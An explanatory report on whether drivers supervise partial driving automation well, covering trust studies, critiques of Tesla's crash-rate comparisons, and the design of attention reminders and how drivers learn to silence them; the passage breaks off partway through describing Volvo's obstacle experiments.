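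The clearest evidence that the way a system is introduced to drivers can affect safety comes from a German simulator study of Level 3 automation. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave 40 people an introduction intended either to raise or to lower their trust in the system. During a 17-minute motorway drive, those given the trust-raising introduction looked less at the road and the instruments and more at a side task. When they had to take over to avoid an obstacle, they were about 1.2 seconds slower on average than the other group. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group.

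This experiment covers most of the steps from message to crash, but its drivers were free to look away. The effect might be weaker at Level 2, where drivers are told to watch the road. The results on overrides are less clear. Taking over was optional in two other situations, and the study's abstract and Singer and Jenness's summary differ on which group was more willing to do so.

An American simulator study, also of Level 3, found a much smaller effect. Participants watched a video that explained the driver's role and the system's limits, then ended with either a reminder of their responsibilities or the future benefits of automation. The ending made little difference to how they monitored the road or took over. Perhaps enthusiasm about future automation affects drivers less than confidence in the car they are using, especially when they have all just heard the same facts about it.

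The closest test for Level 2 is a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study, *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021). In it, 96 people drove a 2015 Infiniti Q50 whose steering system the researchers had modified so that they could set it to perform well or poorly. The researchers also trained drivers to expect either good or poor performance. Some drivers therefore received training that matched the car, while others expected more or less than it could deliver.

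The two versions of the training differed modestly in wording. One said that the system would handle most motorway curves and that drivers might need to intervene "in rare circumstances". The other said that it might have difficulty with curves. After driving for about 45 minutes on public roads, participants moved to a test track, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or simply drive at 40 mph (64 km/h).

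On the seventh run, participants faced one of two hazards without any alert. Either a safety driver used a hidden second steering wheel to steer the car across the lane marking, or the car in front swerved aside to reveal a slower one braking ahead.

On public roads, drivers given the more optimistic training had about three times the odds of keeping their hands off the wheel most of the time, regardless of how well the steering worked. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 9.3, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Training had no significant effect on where drivers looked on public roads. On the track, optimistic training increased the time spent looking away by about 6 percentage points, but only among drivers whose car steered well.

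Russell and colleagues found no effect of training on how long drivers took to resolve the surprise event or on how much they said they trusted the system. The second result makes it doubtful that trust led them to take their hands off the wheel. They may have heard that the steering was good and seen no need to hold on.

The response times are not strong evidence that expectations are harmless, because the researchers measured when the event was over rather than when the driver first reacted. In the event with the slower car, adaptive cruise control could brake enough to end the danger on its own, so a driver who did nothing could still record an ordinary time. Several drivers did nothing and explained that they had wanted to "see what the car would do". In 13 cases across both events, the driver had not reacted after 6 seconds and the experimenter intervened.

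The surprise changed people's behaviour more consistently than the training had. Afterwards, they were less likely to drive with their hands off the wheel and looked away from the road less, particularly during the video task, where the share of time spent looking away fell by 8 percentage points. Yet their stated trust in the system did not fall significantly. People can evidently become more careful without reporting less trust in the car, so trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for watching what drivers do.

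Watching the road more closely may not guarantee that drivers take over better. In a simulator experiment with 32 people, messages on a head-up display every three minutes prevented the usual decline in attention to the road over a 45-minute drive. The messages had no apparent effect on how drivers reacted to a malfunction that the car didn't warn them about, though a study of that size could easily miss a moderate benefit.

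What instructors emphasise may matter more than how much they explain. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) compares three groups in a simulator: one with no training, one that learned about the system's limitations and one that learned about the driver's responsibilities. Only the training on responsibilities improved their driving, and it helped most with events that the training had covered. Such training may help even drivers who already know their responsibilities, as nearly all of Singer and Jenness's participants did, because they can know the rule when asked about it without having thought through what to do when, say, a lorry has stopped ahead.

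### Tesla's conflicting messages

Tesla tells its customers that they must watch the road at all times, and also that its system is nine times safer than a human. A driver who believes the safety claim has less reason to keep watching. But even if the system does crash less often than people do, which Tesla's figure may not establish, it could still make errors that an attentive driver would catch, so the two together would be safer than either alone.

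Musk's statement about texting more directly contradicts the instruction to stay attentive. In December 2025, an X user asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed drivers to text. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." He may have meant only that the car's camera wouldn't trigger a warning, but a driver could reasonably take the reply as permission. Musk didn't say what traffic was suitable. Drivers can't read a message while watching the road, and nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel.

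At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that the company was almost comfortable with letting drivers text, but would look at the safety statistics first. He called texting the "killer app" because people want to do it in the car and many already do. He has also argued that strict monitoring can backfire, because some drivers switch FSD off to avoid its alerts, text while steering with a knee, and then switch it on again. In his view, they would be safer if they left it on.

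This argument deserves to be taken seriously because it compares texting under FSD with what some drivers already do. However, permission to text also affects drivers who would otherwise have kept watching the road. Suppose that 10 drivers in every 100 switch FSD off to text, and that permission persuades another 30 to start texting with it on. The change then makes the roads safer only if the average driver in the first group gains more than three times as much safety as the average driver in the second group loses. Nobody can tell whether that is so without knowing how many drivers are in each group and how well the car drives unsupervised.

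Tesla has also used an on-screen notice that reads, "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." Members of Congress objected to it in a letter in September 2026. Taken literally, the notice encourages a driver the car has just identified as drowsy to start supervising FSD, a task that consists almost entirely of staying alert. The passive fatigue of supervising might also make a sleepy driver sleepier.

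The case for the notice is similar to Musk's case for texting. A drowsy person on the motorway may well drift out of the lane, and FSD would probably keep the car in it. The same reasoning would support letting FSD take over from a heavily distracted driver, as it now can. Using FSD this way is sensible as an emergency measure for the few minutes before the next exit. But the notice doesn't tell drivers to stop and rest, so they could easily read it as advice to carry on. If it recommended both FSD and a stop at the next rest area, it would keep most of the benefit without suggesting that the system makes it safe to drive while sleepy.

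None of the experiments described here tested contradictory messages like these. Russell and colleagues gave some drivers training that did not match the car's abilities, but each driver received only one account of the system. The AutonoDrive materials came closer because they combined an enthusiastic sales pitch with a clear instruction to pay attention. Participants who saw them remembered the instruction but still expected too much of the car. One could reasonably predict the same of Tesla drivers, but the AutonoDrive materials contained no claim that the system was safer than a person or that it was all right to text.

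A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether public statements change how well drivers supervise. Researchers could give every participant the same instruction to supervise the car, then tell one group that it drives more safely than a human, tell another that an executive has said drivers may text, and tell a third nothing more. They would need to record where people looked over several weeks, then see who stepped in when the car failed without warning on a test track. Asking participants whether they knew they had to pay attention would reveal very little, since almost all of them would say yes.

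## What "safer than a human" figures measure

Tesla's "9x safer than a human" figure matches the ratio in the company's quarterly safety report. The October 2026 edition covers the previous 12 months in North America. In that time, Teslas with FSD switched on drove 9.48 billion miles and had 1,579 major collisions, according to Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*.

| Group | Miles per major collision | FSD's distance as a multiple of this |
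|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD on and a driver supervising | 6,006,200 | 1 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 |
| Tesla driven manually, without those features | 845,915 | 7.1 |
| Average US vehicle, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 | 9.1 |

A major collision is one in which an airbag or another restraint fires. Active safety features are aids such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Teslas without them date from before 2014. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was on at any moment in the five seconds before impact, even if the driver had already taken over, and regardless of fault.

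Teslas driven manually with active safety features already go about three times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle in Tesla's figures. FSD was off in those cars, so it can account for at most the remaining factor of three in the ninefold gap.

### What else differs between the groups

Tesla uses a broader definition of a crash for the average vehicle than for its own cars. To get the average, Tesla takes the total miles driven by all American vehicles and divides them by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. A car can need a tow even if no airbag deployed, and a car with a dented bumper counts if the other car was towed. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators pointed out that federal data include a separate airbag category, which would have been a closer match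 to Tesla's count of its own crashes. A Reuters investigation found that Tesla's safety statistics were inflated by a factor of three, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*.

Some errors run the other way. Tesla cites a federal estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Those crashes are missing from the average, while Tesla's cars report their own automatically. (The automatic count has gaps too, since a crash that destroys the car's transmitter may send no data.)

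Tesla also claims 7 times fewer minor collisions than average and 6 times fewer collisions off the highway. It had no directly comparable national figures for either, so it estimated them by applying proportions from its own manually driven fleet to the average for major collisions. Any error in that average affects all three claims.

Vehicle age matters because newer cars have better crash avoidance. The average vehicle on North American roads is 12.6 years old, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier for European regulators. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman criticizes an earlier edition of Tesla's report partly because of the age of this comparison fleet. Age may also affect the comparison between Teslas. The dossier limits the FSD group to cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, but its definition of the manual group has no such limit.

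The effect of road type is easier to estimate. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, reports that interstates carried 26 percent of American miles in 2021 but had only 10 percent of the crashes. Interstates therefore had about a third as many crashes per mile driven as other roads. In 2025, 63 percent of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent of miles driven manually with active safety features. Even if FSD made no difference, this mix of roads would give the FSD group about 17 percent fewer crashes per mile. Road type therefore distorts the comparison, but far too little to explain a threefold gap.

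Tesla's dossier also compares cars on the same type of road. Teslas using FSD had 69 percent fewer major collisions per mile on arterial roads than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, 50 percent fewer on urban collector roads and 40 percent fewer on local streets.

The drivers and circumstances may also differ. Owners who use FSD could be more careful than those who don't. The same owner might use FSD on a dry afternoon and drive manually over an icy hill, so a crash on the hill would count as manual. The bias could also go against FSD if people switch it on when tired or after drinking. Tesla acknowledges in the dossier that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and that they show associations rather than causal effects.

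Tesla also reports that FSD is safer in other countries. In Australia and New Zealand, cars using FSD had 40 percent fewer collisions per kilometre than manually driven Teslas with active safety features, according to techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer after 160 million km*. That result is based on about 90 collisions with FSD on. Tesla claims that FSD is 5.2 times safer in five EU countries, but zecar says this comparison covers only 10 April to 26 July 2026. Both comparisons are between Teslas, so they avoid the problems with the American average, but they don't account for differences in who uses FSD and when.

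General Motors publishes much less. GM (2026) announced in April that customers had driven 1 billion hands-free miles with Super Cruise, but gave no crash rate and no comparison group. In October 2025, the company said customers had driven more than 700 million miles without a crash attributed to the system (Anochie, 2025, *GM Reports Strong Adoption and Zero Crashes for Super Cruise*). At Level 2 the driver is responsible for catching the system's errors, so a manufacturer can attribute almost any crash to the driver. At FSD's published rate, 700 million miles would include about 117 major collisions from all causes. Super Cruise works on motorways, where crashes are rarer, so its total is probably lower, but it can't be worked out from GM's claim.

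### The car and its supervisor

Every FSD mile in Tesla's report had a person in the driver's seat whose job was to prevent crashes. The report therefore compares people driving with FSD to people driving without it. It can't show that the supervision is unnecessary, no matter how large the difference in crash rates is or how well the groups match.

In its dossier for European regulators, Tesla attributes FSD's low collision rates partly to driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over. It argues that judging FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety.

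An invented example shows how much supervising drivers could matter. Suppose a fleet of supervised cars crashes once every 5 million miles, and its drivers prevent one crash every 50,000 miles by braking or steering in time. Over 5 million miles, they prevent 100 crashes and fail to prevent one. Without them, the cars would have crashed 101 times, or about once every 49,500 miles. The supervised fleet is 7.6 times safer than Tesla's figure for the American average, but the same cars without supervision would crash 13 times as often as that average.

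The supervised crash rate would look the same if the drivers had almost nothing to do. Each row below describes an invented fleet with one crash per 5 million supervised miles.

| Drivers avert one crash every | Crashes per 5 million miles without drivers | Miles per crash without drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 miles | 101 | 49,500 |
| 500,000 miles | 11 | 455,000 |
| 50 million miles | 1.1 | 4.5 million |

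The arithmetic assumes that every averted crash would really have happened and that the drivers' overrides caused none.

Readers could tell which row describes Tesla's cars only if Tesla published how often drivers avert crashes. The closest it has come is its claim that version 15 improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or said what the 25 is measured against. The improvement could be from one intervention every 1,000 miles to one every 25,000, or from one every 50,000 miles to one every 1.25 million, and only in the second case would the car be anywhere near ready to drive without a driver.

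The supervised figure also depends on drivers continuing to supervise as they did when Tesla collected the data. If the cars in the first row became 25 times better, they would have about 4 crashes per 5 million miles without drivers, instead of 101. But if their drivers relaxed and prevented only half of those 4, the supervised cars would have about 2 crashes over the same distance, twice as many as before.

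An insurer's discount has the same limitation. Zurich Australia now charges less to Tesla owners who use FSD, and techAU takes this as confirmation that the software reduces claims. It may well do so, but the insured cars still have drivers in them, so the discount doesn't show how safe the software would be on its own.

Crash figures for driverless taxis should be considered separately, because nobody supervises from the driver's seat. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues of cars run by the taxi company Waymo. When operating without a driver, these cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. This is evidence that Waymo's system can drive more safely than people where it operates. The result does not apply to Level 2 systems such as Super Cruise and BlueCruise. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless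 cars crash less often than people* contrasts these systems with Waymo's.

### Does partial automation add anything to emergency braking?

A car with partial automation usually also has emergency braking, which alone prevents many crashes. In a study by government and carmakers, analysed by the research organisation MITRE (2025), cars with emergency braking had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes. UMTRI, the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, has since matched about 12 million GM vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 to more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. Emergency braking led to 57 percent fewer injury crashes in which the GM vehicle hit another from behind. Lane keep assist, which steers briefly when a car drifts, led to 14 percent fewer injury crashes from leaving the road.

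Insurance claims show smaller effects, partly because they include bumps in car parks. In a 2026 study of Mazdas by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, emergency braking alone reduced property damage claims by 13 percent (Axios, *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims*, 2026). Bundles of features reduced claims by up to 39 percent (CollisionWeek, *HLDI Study Finds Bundled Crash Avoidance Systems on Mazda Vehicles Cut Insurance*, 2026).

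Partial automation has to improve on these results to count as a safety feature in its own right. Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states to test whether two early systems did. The cars were Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019, some with ProPILOT Assist, and BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017, some with Driving Assistant Plus. The table compares cars with partial automation to cars with only the relevant crash-avoidance feature, which was emergency braking for rear-end crashes and lane departure prevention for the other crashes. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

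| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits of 35 mph (56 km/h) or less |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue, hitting a car from behind | 26% fewer (0 to 45% fewer) | 43% fewer (20 to 59% fewer) |
| Rogue, leaving the lane | 25% fewer (0 to 44% fewer) | 31% fewer (7 to 49% fewer) |
| BMW, leaving the lane | 11% fewer (32% fewer to 17% more) | No significant difference |

Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT had fewer crashes on motorways than those without it, but the difference was even larger on slow roads (last column), where drivers would seldom have used the system. Something else about these cars or their owners probably explains much of the difference. Better headlights may partly explain the result for lane departures, because the advantage was larger in the dark. People who pay extra for the system may also drive differently.

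How often drivers use partial automation also limits how many crashes it can prevent. Cicchino cites a trial in which drivers had Volvo's Pilot Assist on for 8 to 20 percent of their motorway miles, depending on the version. If Rogue owners used ProPILOT for 20 percent of their motorway miles, and crashes were spread evenly over all their motorway miles, even a perfect system could prevent only 20 percent of their motorway crashes, less than the 26 percent in the table.

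The BMW study could not have distinguished a 10 percent reduction in total crashes from no effect. A system that halved the crash rate whenever it was on would achieve only that reduction if it was on for 20 percent of the miles. The study provides no good evidence that partial automation prevents additional crashes, but it doesn't show that the systems are useless or harmful either.

Other studies that Cicchino reviews mostly agree. HLDI found in 2021 that adding partial automation to the same Nissan and BMW models brought no further drop in claims. Leslie and colleagues (2022) found no meaningful difference in motorway crash risk between GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise. When Goodall (2024) adjusted Tesla's Autopilot figures for the amount of motorway driving, the gap between cars with and without Autopilot shrank.

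Some results are more favourable. LeBlanc and colleagues (2023) found that Cadillac drivers had fewer hard-braking events with Super Cruise on than when driving manually in similar conditions. Tesla reports 74 to 84 percent fewer emergency braking activations with FSD than in manual driving. Both results suggest that the systems keep a sensible distance and drive smoothly. But less hard braking is only an indirect sign of safety, because a car can also fail to brake when it should, as when the Ford in San Antonio hit the Honda with no braking recorded beforehand.

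IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation is a convenience feature, like heated seats. That is fair for the Nissans and BMWs, which had early motorway systems. Only 6 percent of American police-reported crashes in 2021 were interstate crashes of the kinds such systems might prevent. FSD also works on city streets, so it could in principle prevent many more, but results from a 2017 BMW are weak evidence of whether it does.

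### Gaps in the federal crash data

Outsiders can't easily check manufacturers' claims against government records. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. The NTSB found that the data Ford's cars send to the company do not include direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deployment. It also found that manufacturers learned of crashes late and differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information.

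No federal rule requires a car to record what its partial automation was doing, so even investigators who know about a crash may be unable to reconstruct it. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data on these crashes is "likely not comprehensive".

Even a complete list of crashes would not give a crash rate because, as the senators' letter notes, NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles drive. Tesla reported a record 207 crashes with Autopilot or FSD in May 2026, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2025, so crashes could rise even while the rate per mile falls.

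Artvoice also reports that Tesla files 85 percent of Level 2 crash reports and redacts the crash description in nearly every one. Readers of the public file therefore can't tell whether a crash involved FSD or the older Autopilot, or what software the car was running. Tesla's large share does not show that its cars are more dangerous, because a company whose cars automatically report airbag deployments will file more reports than one that has to wait for someone to tell it about a crash.

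## What attention reminders teach drivers

A partly automated car is safe only while its driver supervises it, so manufacturers fit sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. Each sensor detects a sign of attention, such as a hand on the wheel or a face turned towards the windscreen, because it cannot observe attention itself. The car issues a reminder when that sign has been missing for too long. Drivers usually respond within seconds, but over several weeks they also learn how little they need to do for the sensor to detect the sign.

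### What the sensors measure

| Sensor | What it measures | What the software infers | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel force (torque) | Turning force on the wheel | A hand is on the wheel | Misses a hand that holds the wheel still; mistakes a knee for a hand |
| Touch (capacitive) | Contact with the rim | The driver is ready to steer | Accepts a distracted driver with a hand on the wheel |
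| Camera tracking the head | Direction of the face | The driver is looking ahead | Misses glances made with the eyes alone |
| Camera tracking the eyes | Direction of gaze | The driver is watching the road | Accepts a driver who is daydreaming |

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, considers force on the steering wheel too weak a sign on its own. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) gives no points for hands-on monitoring to systems that use only a torque sensor.

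Software uses a camera to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing and assigns that direction to a zone, such as the central screen or a footwell. In the 2022 Mach-E, only looking at the windscreen counts as attentive. Testers distinguish "owl" glances, in which the head turns, from "lizard" glances, in which mostly the eyes move. If the software loses track of the eyes, it can still detect owl glances but misses lizard ones.

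Very dark sunglasses, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the wheel can block the camera's view. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) allows this if the car tells the driver within 10 seconds. To earn points for monitoring during partial automation, the car must also switch the automation off within 10 seconds of the point when the camera can no longer work.

Even perfect gaze tracking would not fully reveal a driver's state. *Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (2026) notes that stress, high workload or reduced readiness may produce no distinctive visible sign. Heart activity and the skin's electrical properties can add evidence, but they are also only indirect signs of the driver's state.

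### From the first alert to lockout

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, documented a complete reminder cycle in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, running Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022. The car had a cabin camera, but at the time Autopilot monitored drivers only through the torque sensor.

1. The sensor registers no turning force for a short time.
2. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and the text "Apply slight turning force to steering wheel." There is no sound.
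3. If the driver does nothing for up to 15 seconds, the icon turns red, the light flashes faster and a short tone sounds.
4. Two short tones follow, usually a few seconds later.
5. A continuous tone sounds and the car slows down. The driver cannot use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip, which is known as a lockout.

The driver can stop the alerts by nudging the wheel, turning one of its scroll wheels or pressing a stalk. Their timing varies with the traffic and the driver's behaviour, and the car sometimes skips stages.

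Designers make the first reminder gentle because a sudden alarm might annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. But a driver looking down at a phone is unlikely to see a silent icon. When reminders escalated, the first stage lasted 13 seconds on average and the second 3 seconds. At 60 mph (97 km/h), a car travels about 430 metres in those 16 seconds, before it begins to slow.

The 2022 Mach-E shows a visual warning and sounds a chime after the driver looks away for 5 seconds, NTSB reports. If the driver is looking at the instrument cluster, where the visual warning appears, the chime sounds only after another 3 seconds of looking there. The car then adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel, and finally brakes to 10 km/h (6 mph) or a stop.

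Under *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2025), Euro NCAP gives points for a quicker sequence. A car may classify drivers as unresponsive if their eyes have not returned to the road 3 seconds after a distraction warning. It then gives a distinct second warning and must begin an emergency manoeuvre within 5 seconds. The manoeuvre therefore begins about 8 seconds after the first warning, half the time Autopilot typically took to reach its final stages.

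### Fourteen new Autopilot drivers

In a collaboration between IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders, about one every 3.2 miles. Of these, 98 percent ended in the silent first stage, after an average of 3.1 seconds.

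| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 percent (95 percent confidence interval 15 to 38 percent), and the rate of escalated reminders fell by 64 percent (23 to 83 percent). Drivers were evidently learning to respond before the alerts became unpleasant. The rates are estimates from a model that allows for differences between drivers.

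Drivers with both hands off the wheel took 2.6 seconds on average to return one in response to a reminder, and this hardly changed over the month. But among drivers who took both hands off again within 10 seconds of a reminder ending, the time they took to do so fell by about 1.1 seconds between the first week and the fourth.

In the first week, drivers already had a hand on the wheel when 80 percent of reminders began, but by the fourth week the figure was 43 percent. Perhaps they saw less point in holding the wheel after finding that it did not prevent reminders.

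Drivers' total time with eyes off the road barely changed as they learned how the reminders worked, although IIHS announced that they looked away more. In the paper, glances down or over the shoulder around first-stage reminders rose by 9 percentage points, but this was nearly offset by an 8-point fall in glances at the central screen. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 points.

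These figures cover only the reminders and the 10 seconds before and after each one, so they can't show how attentive drivers were over whole trips. Gaze data were missing for about a third of first-stage reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and nobody drove without reminders for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the change the reminders caused.

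### How drivers learn to silence an alert

Negative reinforcement is learning in which an action becomes more common because it ends something unpleasant. Here, the action is nudging the steering wheel, which ends the alert. Drivers in the Tesla study ended 63 percent of the reminders by moving the steering wheel with their hands, 3 percent by using a knee or another part of the body, and 14 percent by using the scroll wheels. None of these actions requires the driver to look at the road.

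A torque sensor may trigger a reminder for a driver who holds the wheel perfectly still while watching a lorry drift towards the lane, but not for one who reads a message with a knee against the wheel. Both drivers get immediate feedback about the wheel, but none about how well they were watching unless something goes wrong. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers trained to treat nudging the wheel as paying attention will do so.

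Drivers can also learn when to expect a reminder. Mueller and colleagues cite research by Atwood, Guo and Blanco (2019) in which people developed an internal sense of this timing after fairly brief experience. They also cite a survey in which regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but lockouts far worse. So the easiest strategy for a driver who wants to use a phone is to wait for the first alert, nudge the wheel and carry on. This strategy would produce the rise in first-stage reminders and the fall in escalated ones, although growing confidence in the car could also explain the rise.

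Drivers learn a better habit when a camera monitors their gaze, because they have to look ahead to end the alert. But if a very short glance is enough, they can learn to look up without taking in the traffic.

### When the timer restarts

In the 2022 Mach-E, looking ahead for 0.2 seconds restarts the 5-second timer, a weakness that NTSB identified after the San Antonio crash. Euro NCAP classifies a driver as distracted after either a single look away of 3 to 4 seconds, with the manufacturer choosing the exact limit, or shorter glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 seconds. An earlier protocol, Euro NCAP (2021), gave an example in which the total for shorter glances restarts only after the driver has looked ahead for at least 2 seconds.

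Suppose a driver reads a long message in glances of 2.5 seconds, looking up for 1 second between them. A 3-second timer that restarts whenever the driver looks up never runs out. Under the cumulative rule, the car issues an alert when the fourth glance brings the total to 10 seconds, which is 13 seconds after the first glance began. At 60 mph, the car has travelled about 350 metres by then, about 270 of them while the driver was looking at the message.

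A driver who had learned a rule perfectly could still look away a lot without triggering an alert. In the table, a single long glance is assumed to end once the driver looks ahead for 0.2 seconds.

| Rule | Largest share of time spent looking away without an alert |
|---|---|
| One glance of 5 seconds | 96% |
| One glance of 3 seconds | 94% |
| One glance of 3 seconds, or 10 seconds in total; a 2-second look ahead restarts the total | 79% |
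| 10 seconds in any 30, with no restart | 33% |

Hardly anyone would time their glances this precisely, but the calculation shows that shortening the limit from 5 seconds to 3 achieves little if even the briefest look at the road restarts the timer. Removing the restart, however, would cause needless alerts. A driver who spent 9 seconds on the navigation in short glances, then watched the road for 15 seconds, would get an alert for checking the speedometer for 1 second.

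NTSB lists the 2-second look among Euro NCAP's requirements, but the current rules are looser. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lets the manufacturer declare the restart time and can also award points for other ways of detecting repeated glances. Two cars with full marks may therefore respond differently to the same sequence of glances.

Euro NCAP also lets manufacturers relax the limit for a long glance during partial automation, for example from 3 seconds to 4.5. The stricter limit must still apply in at least one type of critical situation, such as when pedestrians are nearby or the time to collision with the car ahead is 3 seconds or less. The longer limit reduces unnecessary alerts on quiet roads. But if the car fails to detect a stopped lorry, the lorry won't trigger the stricter limit, so the driver gets extra time to look away when doing so is most dangerous.

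### Evidence that reminders work

Drivers in the Tesla study did respond to reminders. They had both hands off the wheel 48 percent of the time in the 10 seconds before a first-stage reminder, 40 percent during it and 35 percent afterwards. Reminders were less likely to escalate when drivers had both hands on the wheel for more of the time. The driver with 12 lockouts also began responding to them faster, and had fewer as the month went on. Some of this may come from getting used to the car, but a driver who responds after 3 seconds is probably better prepared than one who ignores an alarm for 20.

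The evidence on gaze is less encouraging for this design, because the first-stage reminder drew drivers' eyes to the central screen where it appeared. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before the reminder, 56 percent during it and 74 percent afterwards. The share of time they spent looking at the screen rose from 12 percent to 32 percent during the reminder, then fell again.

Better-designed reminders may help keep drivers' eyes on the road. In the simulator, head-up display messages kept up drivers' attention, perhaps partly because they appeared near the line of sight to the road. But the messages came at fixed intervals regardless of what the driver was doing, so the experiment did not test whether drivers would learn to satisfy a sensor.

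Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to change, since nudging the steering wheel can't undo them. Still, three of the four drivers who experienced one tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within 2 seconds. They may not have understood the message. Euro NCAP offers a bonus for locking drivers out after three distractions within 30 minutes, but it caps the total score for monitoring distraction, so a car can earn full marks without the bonus.

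### Missed distraction and nuisance alerts

A more sensitive monitor catches more distraction but also interrupts more people who are driving properly. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025) suggests no more than about 0.05 false alerts an hour, or one every 20 hours, for each main type of distraction. It also suggests that monitors detect 80 percent of cases for most types of long distraction, and 60 percent for repeated short glances and phone use. Manufacturers do not have to meet these indicative figures.

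If misses were independent, a car that detects 60 percent of episodes of inattention would miss three in a row only about 6 percent of the time. But a camera that can't see through a driver's sunglasses may miss every episode.

Euro NCAP counts an alert as false only if it does not fit the manufacturer's own definition of distraction. In the Tesla study, about half of the first-stage reminders came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which would be around ten an hour at 60 mph. Autopilot checked for turning force, so the sensor had worked correctly. But a driver holding the wheel and watching the road would reasonably have called the reminder a nuisance. Euro NCAP's test drivers therefore also note irrelevant alerts on public roads, and the programme may withhold points if the problem is serious.

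Nuisance alerts may make drivers less willing to cooperate with monitoring. In a 2025 survey, *Evaluating Driver Perceptions of Integrated Safety Monitoring Systems*, people who trusted the monitoring to be accurate were more likely to say they would change their driving in response to it, and they tolerated more false alarms. The survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, and cooperative people may be more trusting to begin with. But it lends some support to Musk's concern that strict monitoring leads drivers to switch the automation off.

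Many manufacturers have made their safeguards too lenient. In 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems and found only one acceptable overall (Krisher, 2024, *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test*). Most did not check attention adequately or warn strongly enough. IIHS also tests whether drivers can deliberately fool the monitoring. Since then, the European Union has made distraction warnings compulsory in all new cars. Tesla now monitors drivers with the cabin camera, and Musk's remark about texting suggests that its limits vary with traffic, but he gave no figures.

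Some protection doesn't depend on the driver responding to an alert. Euro NCAP rewards cars that, within 1 second of the driver looking away, set the collision warning or emergency braking to start at least 0.2 seconds earlier. At 60 mph, a car travels about 5 metres in 0.2 seconds. This change doesn't interrupt the driver, and nudging the wheel can't cancel it, but it helps only with hazards that the car has detected.

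## Why a watching driver may still not step in

An attention reminder can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but the driver must then decide whether to step in. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested that decision at Volvo in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They had 106 people supervise a car that drove almost faultlessly on a test track for half an hour, then met an obstacle in its lane. Of the 76 drivers whose car did not respond to the obstacle, 21 (28 percent) hit it, almost all of them while looking at it.

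### Half an hour of good driving, then an obstacle

The car was a 2016 Volvo XC90 running software written for the test. It followed a robot-driven car travelling at up to 70 km/h (43 mph) on a track with no other traffic. The participants all worked for Volvo, though not on developing automation, and two researchers rode with them.

The obstacle was an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. Drivers could first see it from a crest, about 11 seconds away. The car in front then blocked their view until it swerved around the obstacle, about 3 seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The researchers told all the drivers to supervise throughout and said they could override the automation at any time by steering or braking.

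| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | The car can drive itself for the whole trip, but supervise it | None | The car braked; 1 driver steered before it did |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's responsibility | To look ahead | 5 crashed (31%) |
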